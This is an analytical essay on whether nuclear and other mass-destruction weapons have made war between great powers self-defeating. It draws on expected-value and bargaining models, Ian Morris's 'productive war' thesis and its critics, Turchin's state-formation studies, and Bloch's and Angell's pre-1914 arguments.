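# Whether planet-scale weapons end the gains from war, and where conflict becomes self-defeating

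## The argument and the threshold it depends on

A war is self-defeating when the expected losses to the side that starts it exceed anything that side could win. Many rulers have ruined themselves by attacking a neighbour, usually because they lost. Some historians and strategists make the stronger claim that war between the most powerful states became self-defeating even for the victors during the twentieth century, because weapons could by then destroy more than any victor could gain.

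The argument begins with the claim that war once benefited at least some societies. Morris (2012), in *The Evolution of War*, uses the term "productive war" for fighting that created larger societies, which then pacified themselves internally and grew richer. This differs from the more familiar idea that wars speed up invention. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2019) in *No true war is bad?* on the blog Crooked Timber, expected to find the invention argument, which he thinks he has refuted. He instead encountered an argument he considered much stranger, that war made big states like the Roman Empire, which then delivered peace and prosperity. If the benefit of war comes from the large, orderly state it leaves behind, a war can produce that benefit only if such a state survives it.

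Destructive power then grew and became cheaper. Roland (1997), in *Technology and War*, points out that the hydrogen bomb made destruction on an enormous scale affordable, at least for the superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals with a combined force of more than five billion tons of TNT, about a ton for every person alive in the late 1980s. Intercontinental missiles could deliver the warheads to any target in the other country.

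At some point, the destruction a war could cause exceeded the most anyone could gain from it. In Morris's version, the twentieth century's wars produced weapons that "transformed the payoffs from aggression". Conquest had built the large states of the past, but uniting the whole planet by conquest would now have required a war between the two superpowers, which could have killed everyone the new state would have governed. On this argument, a rational society has had nothing to gain from such a war since then.

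The political scientist John Mueller argues that war between great powers had become self-defeating before anyone built an atomic bomb, so the bomb was overkill. Game Theory 101's *Is War Obsolete?* summarises his reasoning. The two world wars were already unimaginably deadly, and a rerun with modern industry would be far worse even without nuclear weapons. Falling from a twenty-storey building is worse than falling from a ten-storey one, but a rational person goes to great lengths to avoid both.

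Strategists quickly drew a practical conclusion from the bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* recounts how Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, dropped sea power within days of Hiroshima and started work on a book about atomic strategy. In it he wrote that the military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars and must from now on be to avert them. It would do so through deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a cost greater than its benefit. Scholars of international politics took longer to give the cost of war a central place. By Zagare's account, the conventional wisdom held that unequal power led to major wars and that a careful balance kept the peace. When evidence mounted that both world wars had broken out between roughly equal sides, theorists brought in the cost of war to explain the discrepancy. That history is a reason for some caution,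 since a variable added to rescue a theory still needs to be tested independently.

The weapons in question are usually called weapons of mass destruction, a category that includes nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Failure of war and its weapons* (Rogers, 2025) treats the first three as the main groups and nuclear weapons as the most destructive of them as currently developed. Two nuclear bombs that were small by later standards killed at least 150,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Because the weapons in this category have very different effects, an argument that holds for hydrogen bombs may not apply to nerve gas.

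### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on this subject often treat three claims as one: that war no longer pays, that it no longer happens, and that rivalry no longer brings progress. Any one could be true while the other two are false.

The threshold directly concerns only one of the three questions, whether an attacker gains more from war than it loses.

Conflicts between states have become more common since 2012, when Morris wrote that war between states had almost disappeared since the fall of the Soviet Union, except when the United States decided to wage it. Uppsala University's conflict data programme counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). Including civil wars, 65 conflicts involved at least one state, also a record, and 13 of them killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year.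 The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses the same data, lists fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia among the clashes between states.

These are counts of conflicts, and a border clash adds as much to the total as an invasion does, so they don't show that the world has returned to wars on the scale of 1914 or 1939. Still, Uppsala names four of the eight interstate conflicts (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Israel and Syria), and all four involve at least one state with nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Nuclear weapons have therefore not ended war altogether.

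That doesn't refute the first claim, because a state can start a war that leaves it much worse off. Nor does the absence of a war show that fighting it would have been self-defeating. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but fear of the losses may not be the reason. Mueller, in *The Stupidity of War*, thinks the Soviet leadership embraced the idea of international revolution but never saw direct war as a way to spread it, so that "there was nothing to deter". If he is right, the long peace is very little evidence about whether either side would have gained from a war.

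Morris thinks rivalry kept producing gains after the superpowers could no longer fight. He describes the Cold War as a war of production, waged through standards of living, with washing machines and video games in place of tanks and missiles. Mueller similarly holds that countries now win prestige through economic progress, a good Olympics or a rocket to the moon. These are interpretations, and neither man offers a measurement, but they are enough to show that competition can remain profitable after war no longer is.

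### When attacking is worth it

The threshold is the level of expected destruction above which starting a war is worse for the attacker than not starting it. Defining it precisely requires six quantities.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack. G is the value of the prize, perhaps a province, and p is the chance of winning it. c is the ordinary loss of soldiers, money and equipment that the attacker suffers whether or not it wins. D is the attacker's own loss in a catastrophe, in the same units as G. The chance of that catastrophe is q if the state attacks and r if it does not.

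Attacking is then worth pG − c − qD on average. Holding back is worth −rD, because a state that stays at home can still suffer the disaster. Attacking is the better choice when

pG − c > (q − r)D.

The left side is what the attacker would expect to gain if this were an ordinary war. The right side is the extra catastrophe it expects to bring on itself by fighting.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of winning it is 60 per cent and the ordinary cost is 20. The left side is then 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40. The attack stops being worthwhile when the size of the catastrophe reaches 40 divided by q − r, the added chance of catastrophe.

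| Chance of catastrophe if the state attacks (q) | Chance if it does not (r) | Added chance (q − r) | Threshold for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | none |

If disaster is certain to follow an attack, a loss of 40, less than half the value of the prize, is enough to deter it. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, the loss has to be 4,000, or forty times the prize. A state that runs a 1 per cent risk of losing everything it has would therefore break even by taking a province worth one fortieth of that total. Even an extremely destructive weapon might fail to protect the province if the attacker can keep the risk small enough.

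The bottom two rows concern a state that is already in danger, perhaps because it fears a false alarm or a war that someone else starts. If the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent even when the state does not attack, attacking adds only two percentage points, and the threshold rises from 400 to 2,000. The state is therefore harder to deter than one with r = 0, even though it faces more danger. If the chance is 10 per cent either way, no catastrophe is large enough to deter, because the attacker expects the same risk whatever it does. If not attacking is the riskier option, with r larger than q, the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to strike first.

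The threshold depends on both the size of the disaster and how much attacking raises the chance of it. Arguments about planet-scale weapons tend to focus on D, which is easy to picture, but a state can shrink the right-hand side just as well by finding a way to attack that barely changes q.

Mueller's objection also fits the condition. If we leave out the catastrophe and raise the ordinary cost of fighting from 20 to 60, the left side falls to zero and the attacker no longer gains, even without nuclear weapons. Whether real wars had already reached that point before 1945 depends on the size of c and G in particular cases.

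This is a simplified illustration, and the numbers are not estimates. A real government doesn't know q or r to within a factor of ten. The condition covers only a single decision and assumes that a leader can measure a lost city and a captured province on the same scale. It also assumes that the prize keeps its value if the catastrophe happens, which is absurd when the catastrophe is large enough.

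The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) notes that war may be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population suffers the losses. He sets that possibility aside to study states as single actors, though he believes it is very important in practice. A war that is well past the threshold for a country can therefore still benefit its leader.

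### Why a deal should be possible, and why wars happen anyway

The condition also leaves out negotiation, which the attacker can choose instead of fighting or doing nothing. The political scientist James Fearon built his article around that option, and his bargaining model has become a standard starting point for thinking about the causes of war.

Two states, A and B, are in dispute over a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Each side pays a cost of war, cA for A and cB for B, which Fearon measures relative to the value of the prize. The expected value of war is therefore p − cA for A and 1 − p − cB for B. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − cA. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means A's share must be less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB to war. This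 range exists as long as fighting has a cost, and its width is cA + cB, unless it is cut off at 0 or 1.

In Fearon's example, two players have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Since fighting usually destroys part of what states could divide, why don't they agree on a division beforehand? Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war.

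A war can be inefficient without being self-defeating. In the worked example, an attacker facing no risk of catastrophe expects to come out 40 ahead of doing nothing, even though a settlement could have left it at least as well off. By Fearon's standard, the conquests of the ancient world were inefficient too. The further claim about modern weapons is that the attacker would now do better to stay at home and get nothing. Fearon's model gives the same threshold as the worked example. With q = 0.1, r = 0 and D = 400, the attacker's total expected cost is 20 for the fighting plus 40 for the risk of catastrophe, or 0.6 of the prize. Its lower limit in Fearon's model, p − cA, is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so it will accept any share, however small, rather than fight.

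As the cost of war rises, both sides prefer a wider range of deals to fighting. With p still at 0.6 and a cost of 0.1 to each side, both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If each side's cost is 0.5, the range runs from 0.1 to 1 (the formula gives 1.1, but A can't have more than all of it). Peace is then much easier to reach, because nine-tenths of all possible divisions are acceptable to both sides instead of a fifth. But the deals at both ends of the range are now very lopsided, and at the top B would rather hand over everything than fight.

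The benefit goes to whichever side can leave the other to decide whether to fight. In one version of Fearon's model, A seizes a share and B must either accept it or go to war. If A knows B's costs, it does best to seize as much as p + cB, which gives it 0.7 of the prize when the costs of war are low and the whole prize when they are ruinous. If B makes the seizure instead, A must accept it and ends up with 0.1. Threats can therefore still bring gains even when both sides would hate the war, and those gains may be larger than when war was less destructive.

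If a deal is always there to be had, something has to explain why states miss it. Fearon gives three reasons.

One is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have good reason to lie about them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides on the model, explains that a state whose costs of war seem low gets better offers, so every state has an incentive to understate them. Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said so, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

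High costs make it much easier for two overconfident sides to settle. Suppose each side is 70 per cent sure of winning a prize worth 1. With costs of 0.1, each thinks war is worth 0.6, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. With costs of 0.5, each thinks war is worth only 0.2, which leaves plenty of room for a settlement. At that level, even two sides certain of winning could agree to an even split. Uncertainty about the other side's resolve can still lead to war. Fearon shows that a state unsure of its rival's costs will often do best to demand enough to run some risk of war, unless its own costs are too high.

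States may also fight because they can't always bind themselves to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but, with no sheriff, can't trust each other not to shoot first. The problem also arises when one state is growing stronger. It can promise to be reasonable later, but nothing will hold it to that promise, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. In the slides' two-round version, where next year matters as much as this year, the declining state fights whenever its rival's chance of winning is about to more than double.

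If that chance is about to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the declining state attacks even when the rival offers it the entire prize for the first round. Over a wide range, how much harm it expects from war makes no difference, because a state that would suffer more from war can also expect to be forced into worse terms later. The declining state prefers to wait only if that harm exceeds 0.6 of the prize's value in a single round, so great enough harm prevents this kind of war too.

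The last reason is that some stakes can't be divided. Fearon finds this less convincing, since states can usually pay each other off or trade one issue against another. His example is the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set off the war between France and Prussia in 1870. He remarks that doubtless nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate year by year. In the model, an indivisible prize gives A a share of either 0 or 1. At p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1, both sides prefer a settlement to war only if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7, so one side will always prefer to fight. At costs of 0.5, B would rather let A have the prize than fight.

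## How war is said to have driven progress

The fullest case that war once brought gains comes from Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, who followed his 2012 article with a book, *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014). In an extract published by Defense One as *War, What Is It Good For?* (2014), he calls war mass murder but argues that over the long run it has made humanity safer and richer.

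Morris's claim is about what happens "over the long run," whereas the condition pG − c > (q − r)D weighs one attacker's gains and losses in a single war. He compares whole societies centuries apart, so he can call a war productive even if it ruined the ruler who started it, provided a larger and more orderly state came out of it.

### From farming to empires

Morris starts at the end of the last ice age. The plants and animals that people could domesticate were densest in a band he calls the "lucky latitudes", roughly 20 to 35 degrees north in Eurasia and from 15 degrees south to 20 degrees north in the Americas. Farming began there, which let far more people live on the same land.

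Foragers who lost a fight could usually move elsewhere. Farmers couldn't move as easily, because the surrounding land had filled up and leaving meant abandoning cleared fields, irrigation channels and houses. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro named this condition circumscription in 1970. Losers with nowhere to go were often absorbed into the winners' society through what Morris calls an extremely nasty process of rape, slaughter, impaling and enslavement.

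A ruler who has absorbed his neighbours has a reason to stop them killing one another, since feuding subjects make poor soldiers and taxpayers. Morris borrows the economist Mancur Olson's image of the stationary bandit, who stays in one place and does better by taxing people than by plundering them. The peace rulers kept for these reasons also let trade and population grow, and this growth paid for larger armies, which could conquer more land.

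The dates fit this order of events. Morris puts domestication in Southwest Asia around 7500 BCE and the region's first cities and central governments around 3500 BCE. Elsewhere, states also generally appeared three or four thousand years after domestication. The largest empires of the first millennium BCE were about ten times the size of the largest in the second millennium BCE, and around the year 1 Rome and Han China each ruled more than fifty million people.

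### How firm the death rates are

The claim that all this made people safer depends on estimates of how many died violently. Some of Morris's figures come from the article and others from a newspaper piece he wrote about the book, and the basis for them varies widely.

| Population | Share dying violently | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age societies | 10–20% | Anthropologists' estimates |
| Roman, Han and Mauryan (Indian) empires | 2–5% | Morris's guess |
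| Eurasia's lucky latitudes, 200–1400 CE | 5–10% | Morris's guess |
| World, twentieth century | 1–2% | Estimated killings divided by lives lived |
| World since 2000 | 0.7% | United Nations |

Morris acknowledges that his estimate of 2–5 per cent for violent deaths in the ancient empires involves guesswork. No reliable statistics survive, so he used literature, art and scattered excavations, and assumed that the rate lay between the prehistoric and modern figures. The estimate therefore can't serve as independent evidence that empires reduced violence.

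The twentieth-century figure looks more solid, but it depends on the denominator. Hot Air's *In the long run, wars make us safer and richer* (2015), which excerpts the newspaper piece, divides the 100 to 200 million people killed by the roughly 10 billion who lived during the century to get 1 to 2 per cent. But about six billion of those people were still alive in 2000, so violence caused 2.5 to 5 per cent of the roughly four billion deaths. If the survivors die violently at the United Nations' rate of 0.7 per cent, the share of all 10 billion lives comes to between 1.4 and 2.4 per cent. Either way the rate is well below 10 to 20 per cent, though the drop may be smaller than the tenfold one Morris describes. The page of his own department, Stanford Classics, puts the century's figure lower still, at fewer than one person in a hundred.

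The Stone Age figure is the weakest. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, the anthropologist Brian Ferguson points out that the study found killings made up about 2 per cent of deaths in samples from the Old World Paleolithic and the New World Archaic period, compared with the commonly cited 15 to 25 per cent. If 2 per cent is right, people in the twentieth century were about as likely to die violently as early foragers were.

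*Origins of Warfare and Violence* argues instead that war in societies without rulers was extremely common and probably killed a larger share of people than war between more complex societies. Excavation doesn't easily settle the matter because, as Hernández explains in *Is War Inevitable?*, archaeologists often can't tell a death in battle from one caused by some other injury.

Both sides could be partly right if killing was rare among early foragers and rose as people settled and crowded together. Morris thinks crowding gave people more to fight about. In that case, states reduced violence that farming had made worse, which is a smaller achievement than rescuing humanity from its natural condition.

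### Wars that broke societies up

War did not always build larger states, even on Morris's account. He argues that between about 200 and 1400 CE, Eurasia's richest farming regions were stuck in a cycle in which conquerors built great kingdoms and "counterproductive" wars broke them up again. Charlemagne's empire lasted less than a century, and the Guptas in India and the Tang in China also built large states that fell apart.

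Morris blames the horse for much of this. Herders on the steppe, the grassland that runs from Manchuria to Hungary, had bred horses big enough to carry raiders into the empires to the south. Plagues probably travelled the same routes, striking Rome and China from the 160s. Empires also had to keep large cavalry forces on distant frontiers, and these armies were strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Wars between states became smaller and killed fewer people, but he thinks the overall rate of violent death rose because weaker governments could no longer keep order at home.

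*Blood and Leviathan*, a review in *Reason*, objects that Morris seems to call a war productive when a stable state follows and unproductive when one doesn't. If so, the claim that productive wars build stable states is true by definition, and something other than war must explain which kind of war a society gets. The steppe explanation also fits some places badly. Europe suffered no major nomad invasion between 955 and 1240, and the Mongols withdrew the year after they came, but Germany and Italy became more fragmented. The review's own explanation is that farming societies kept running into the limits of their food supply.

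In Stanford Magazine's *On the Spoils of War* (2014), political scientist Francis Fukuyama offers a way to repair Morris's argument. Tribes in highland New Guinea have fought one another for some 40,000 years without building larger societies, so fighting alone can't be enough to produce them. He suggests asking how much organisation a weapon requires. Mounted raiders could defeat societies far more sophisticated than their own. Guns reversed the advantage, because only wealthy and complex states could make and use them well. This test is useful because a historian can apply it before knowing how a war turned out.

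### Guns, ships and the bomb

In Morris's account, guns closed the steppe to raiders and ocean-going ships opened the rest of the world to Europeans. States in Western Europe were too evenly matched to conquer one another, so they expanded overseas, and by the twentieth century European empires and emigrants had taken over at least half of the planet's land and people. Morris calls this expansion the most violent conflict the world had seen and also the most productive. Britain added what he calls liberal empire, which tied countries together through trade that the British navy protected.

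Nuclear weapons ended the sequence. By Morris's figures, a Soviet–American exchange in the 1980s aimed only at each side's nuclear forces would probably have killed 300 million people on the first day, and strikes on cities would have killed more than a billion over the following weeks. Many people concluded that only a world government could remove the danger, but the only historical way to create one was the war it was meant to prevent. Morris sees two possible outcomes. War may keep changing into something less destructive, as it did when the superpowers competed over living standards, or productive war may turn counterproductive on an unprecedented scale.

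The reviewer in Prospect's *Book review* (2014) thinks Morris gives too much credit to a long civilising process, and that nuclear weapons alone prevented a third world war. John Q questions the statistics, noting that if such a war had happened, there would be no newspaper articles celebrating the decline of violence. The low average death rate since 1945 comes from a history in which the worst did not happen, so it leaves out the risk people were running.

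Leaving out the risk of a catastrophic war could be a large omission. Suppose the chance of a war that kills a billion people is one in a thousand each year. The expected toll is then a million deaths a year, or 1.7 per cent of the about 60 million annual deaths from all causes. That is more than twice the United Nations' figure for violence of every kind. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, but anyone who wants to show that the world has become safer has to estimate the chance of such a war.

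### Testing whether war built states

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist and now builds mathematical models of history, has tried to test the first part of Morris's argument, that war produced large states. In 2013 he and three colleagues published a simulation, *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies*, which divided a map of Africa and Eurasia into cells whose communities fought their neighbours. War intensified as chariots and then cavalry spread, and rugged land made conquest harder. Institutions that hold large groups together took resources to maintain, so they survived only where war was intense enough to destroy the groups that lacked them.

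The simulated states appeared in much the same places and periods as real ones did between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, and the model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the historical record. When the researchers removed the spread of military technology, the figure fell to 16 per cent. But they had assumed that war was the force that rewarded strong institutions. The match shows that war could have driven the rise of these states, but it doesn't rule out causes the simulation left out.

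In the later study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared rival explanations. They used Seshat, a databank of world history, to follow 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. For each century they measured a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and the sophistication of its government. They then tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes to see which best predicted the next century's values.

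The spread of iron weapons and cavalry was the strongest predictor by a wide margin. The variety of weapons and armour, the productivity of farming and the time since farming began were also predictors. Trade, money, irrigation, public works, social class and belief in punishing gods had little or no consistent effect. The best models that combined farming with public goods and trade trailed by 23 to 63 points on the score used here, and statisticians consider a model that trails by more than 10 to have essentially no support.

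The fitted equation predicts social scale, an index of population, territory and the size of the largest city on which one point is a tenfold increase. In the equation, the arrival of iron and cavalry together adds 0.32 points in the first century, roughly doubling a society's scale, and growth continues for several centuries before levelling off. Farming alone didn't guarantee large states. Of 88 regions where agriculture was common by 500 BCE, 23 per cent had produced no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres by 1500.

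*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether large states make better weapons, rather than better weapons making states larger. It found that a state's size and administration did not predict its military technology, while world population, a central position on trade and communication routes, and major inventions such as riding did. Hawaii offers a small natural experiment. At least four chiefdoms divided the islands when James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Soon after Western guns became available, Kamehameha I used them to unite the archipelago.

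Morris treats mounted raiders as the main reason that war turned counterproductive, but Turchin and colleagues find that the largest empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached a region. Both could be true, since the threat of raids may have pushed farming societies to unite and later helped to break them up. If so, cavalry helped build empires in one period and destroy them in another, which makes it hard to classify in Fukuyama's way, by how much organisation a weapon needs.

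The 2022 study also measures war indirectly. Turchin and colleagues count kinds of weapons and armour, reasoning that people buy expensive protection when their neighbours threaten them, and they report a correlation above 0.9 between this count and a measure of how intense warfare was. The more serious limit is that the study measures the size and organisation of states, but not whether people in the larger ones were less likely to die violently or were better off. The evidence therefore supports Morris's claim that war produced larger, more organised states much more strongly than his claim that those states made people safer and better off.

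The field also has few independent tests. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, built another simulation of the Old World and could match the historical record only by adding several military and agricultural advances in particular regions at particular times. This suggests that local accidents mattered as well as the general pressure of war. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research in Turchin's field, six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity draw on Seshat, so errors in that databank would affect most of them.

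### Who paid, and whether peace could have done it

Even if conquest made later generations safer, the people who died in it gained nothing. The reviewer in Prospect notes that the European empires killed millions, and the diseases they carried killed millions more, before the survivors could enjoy any imperial peace. Morris concedes that rates of violent death were far higher in some colonies, naming the Americas in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and the Congo in the late nineteenth. His averages can still improve because they include the growing population of survivors and their descendants. They don't show whether the victims would have accepted their losses in exchange for that later safety.

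A state can also keep order without being prosperous. Fukuyama points out that North and South Korea are equally good at controlling violence, though one is an impoverished dictatorship and the other a liberal democracy. On his account, military competition made states strong, while the rule of law and democracy came from groups that resisted state power. The violence of the English Civil War and the American Revolution mainly restrained states and did little to enlarge them.

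Morris accepts that societies can in principle unite by agreement, but he thinks that in practice such agreement has always rested on force. John Q offers the counterexample of the European Union, whose members formed it because they were determined to avoid war. He adds that two or three dozen states now occupy the territory of the Roman Empire, although by Morris's argument nearly two thousand years of fighting should have merged them. Morris could reply that American military power protected Western Europe while it integrated, so the union still depended on force, though not on conquest.

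The reviewer in Reason offers older alternatives to large empires, chiefly networks of small political units such as those of Southeast Asia from the seventh to the fifteenth century. Greek states in the centuries after Alexander were also politically divided and highly innovative. These networks show that large empires weren't the only workable arrangement, but not that the alternatives were safer, because nobody has established how much violence the networks suffered. The reviewer also asks why sustained growth began in divided Europe, when China had been a large and orderly empire for centuries. Rulers with rivals had reason to encourage the inventors and merchants whom a secure emperor could safely suppress.

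This last argument relies on competition between states but not on conquest. The military historian Jeremy Black criticizes the evidence for conquest more broadly. In *War! What is it Good For?*, Black (2014) faults Morris for treating things that happened together as cause and effect, and calls Morris's book "overly monocausal". The Seshat study partly addresses this criticism on the size of states, because it compares war with other possible causes, but Black's objection still stands on wealth and safety.

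### War as a source of invention

War might also bring progress by making governments spend heavily on research. The best evidence comes from the United States in the Second World War, when a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, paid for one of the largest programmes of applied research in the country's history. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention the agency funded and found that its spending set off clusters of technology firms across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. One example is Route 128 outside Boston, America's leading technology corridor before Silicon Valley (American Economic Association, *Research Highlights Podcast*).

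The clusters seem to have kept growing after the war because firms gained from being near other firms and new ideas led to further ones. In the 2020 version of *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat add that the programme permanently shifted American invention towards the fields the agency had funded. This shift does not show that the country invented more in total, because scientists who worked on military projects might otherwise have discovered other things, and a field can grow by drawing people away from neighbouring fields.

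In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan studied six technologies with wide uses: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers, the internet and space technology. He thought American military research and purchasing played an important part in all of them, and that most would have arrived considerably later without that support. He worried that governments might not pay for research on that scale without a major war or the threat of one.

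In both cases the progress came from government spending rather than from the fighting. The fighting took place almost entirely outside the continental United States, which kept its laboratories and factories intact, and most of Ruttan's later examples come from years when the superpowers were arming without fighting each other. A government could in principle fund the same research in peacetime. The obstacle is political, and a nuclear war would not help overcome it, since it would destroy the universities and firms that turned wartime research into new industries.

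### Hanson's worry about peace

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has raised a different concern that applies even if war never led to any inventions. Some features of a culture, such as its shared norms about family or status, are hard for individuals to change. Hanson thinks these features improve mainly through competition between whole cultures, in which cultures with harmful norms shrink, die out or copy their rivals. He compares cultures to species, and argues that selection between species matters more in the long run than selection within them.

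Hanson thinks this process has nearly stopped. States merged hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, he describes how travel, talk and trade then merged national elites into a single global culture. Wealth, health and peace made it rare for any culture to die. Norms still change quickly, often because activists push for changes that have little to do with a society's survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift. The main pressure left is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have much effect. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he told an audience in 2024 that the problem scared him.

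Turchin agrees that cooperation would unravel without competition between societies, but doesn't think the competition has to be violent. In the comments below his post *A Productive Way of War*, he says that people should be able to keep the rivalry between groups and "dispense with the killing and maiming part", as firms do in a market. A reader of another of his posts, *War What Is It Good For*, argued that a substitute for war would need something like bankruptcy. Markets work partly because bankruptcy removes badly run firms and lets others take over what they owned, but the reader saw no peaceful equivalent for a state that has collapsed into civil war.

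Other replies question how much Hanson's argument explains. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* found the drift plausible but could not see why falling populations should halt innovation, as Hanson expects. That prediction seems to assume that progress is proportional to population. Selection also works poorly with only a few hundred national cultures, because luck and geography would decide many contests. A country might win a war because it had oil or a large neighbour as an ally, even if its family norms were harming it.

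Bringing war back would not solve Hanson's problem, because conquest is one of the ways the world lost its cultural variety. The large states that Morris credits with making people safer did so by absorbing smaller societies, which left fewer cultures to compete. War between countries with large nuclear arsenals could hardly select for anything, since it might destroy the well-run society along with the badly run one.

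## The First World War, which Bloch and Angell had said could not pay

Decades before the atomic bomb, two writers concluded that great powers could no longer gain from fighting each other, and the First World War soon tested their arguments. In terms of the condition pG − c > (q − r)D, Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had financed railways in the Russian Empire, argued that the cost of fighting, c, had become ruinous and that the chance of winning outright, p, had fallen almost to zero. Norman Angell, an English-born journalist living in Paris, argued that the prize, G, was worth nothing to a modern nation.

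### Bloch on the cost of fighting

Bloch spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. *Is War Now Impossible?*, the 1899 English version of the last volume, includes a long conversation in which he explains his case to the journalist W. T. Stead, who chose the title. Bloch preferred to say that war had become impossible "except at the price of suicide". He meant a war of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy against France and Russia, not colonial campaigns or small frontier wars.

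Bloch's reasoning starts with the rifle. By the 1890s a soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and smokeless powder hid him. By the estimates Bloch collected, 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards, and an attacker needed to outnumber the defenders by eight to one. He therefore expected both armies to dig in, facing each other across ground that nobody could cross. He thought generals would try to cross it anyway until they had lost so many men that they gave up.

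The war would then become a siege of whole countries. Bloch expected ten million men under arms, each costing about eight shillings a day, or about £1.46 billion a year in total. That was more than his estimate for all of Europe's wars between Waterloo and 1878. Germany's harvest of 1895 would have left it without bread for 102 days of the year, and mobilisation would take half the able-bodied workers from the fields. Hunger would reach the industrial cities first, where socialists were strongest. He expected famine and bankruptcy to settle the war, and perhaps revolution too.

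Bloch knew of only one recent attempt by a European government to study any of this. A French minister named Burdeau had asked a committee of economists how the population would get its bread in wartime. The army objected, and the government shelved the inquiry.

### Angell on the worth of the prize

In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1909) describes his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though people often say he thought war was impossible. He argued that a nation could still conquer another but would gain nothing its people wanted.

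Angell argues that a conqueror gains nothing by either seizing property or respecting it. Modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts that cross borders, so if the conqueror seizes property, credit collapses and his own banks and merchants suffer too. If he respects property, the wealth stays with the people who already own it. Angell writes that no individual German got any Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, just as London would be no richer if it annexed Hertfordshire.

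He adds that small states prosper with almost no army. At the prices he quotes, investors paid 96 for a Belgian bond yielding 3 a year but only 82 for a German one, so Belgium could borrow at about 3.1 per cent and Germany at about 3.7. Military power therefore did not lead to lower borrowing costs. But bond prices were a poor measure of safety, since within a few years the German army occupied nearly all of Belgium.

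The Alsace example also leaves out the German state, which gained taxpayers, recruits and Lorraine's iron ore even if no private citizen gained a farm. A government that values power may want territory that does not raise its people's incomes.

Angell thought states armed because they feared attack, and that rivals would lose the motive to attack once public opinion grasped that conquest was useless. He did not forecast peace, since that change depended on persuading the public, and by 1914 he had not persuaded enough people.

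### What the war cost, and what the winners got

Some 10 million soldiers and 7 million civilians died, according to Time. Bloch had largely foreseen the trenches, the ten million men and the hunger. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and the Ottoman Empire lost their monarchies. The sociologist Michael Mann, writing in New Left Review, concludes that everyone lost heavily except two outsiders, the Americans and the Bolsheviks.

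Bloch was wrong to think that Russia could bear a war best because it grew more grain than it ate. Russia's government was the first of the four to fall, in March 1917, after bread riots in the capital. Russia still had grain but could not get enough of it to the cities, a problem Bloch had foreseen for countries whose armies took over the railways. His full study did predict a revolution in Russia, according to *Overcoming War* (Sapper, 2008). He was also wrong that generals would soon give up attacking, that city dwellers lacked the stamina for a long siege, and that neither side could win. British and French commanders were still looking for a breakthrough in 1917, and Germany asked for an armistice in 1918.

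The victors' gains were real but small compared with their losses and spending. France recovered Alsace and Lorraine, which had fewer than two million inhabitants, but lost about 1.4 million soldiers. Britain and France took over most of Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Middle East. Germany paid the victors a total of roughly 20 billion gold marks in reparations, about £1 billion. The war had increased Britain's national debt alone by more than £6 billion.

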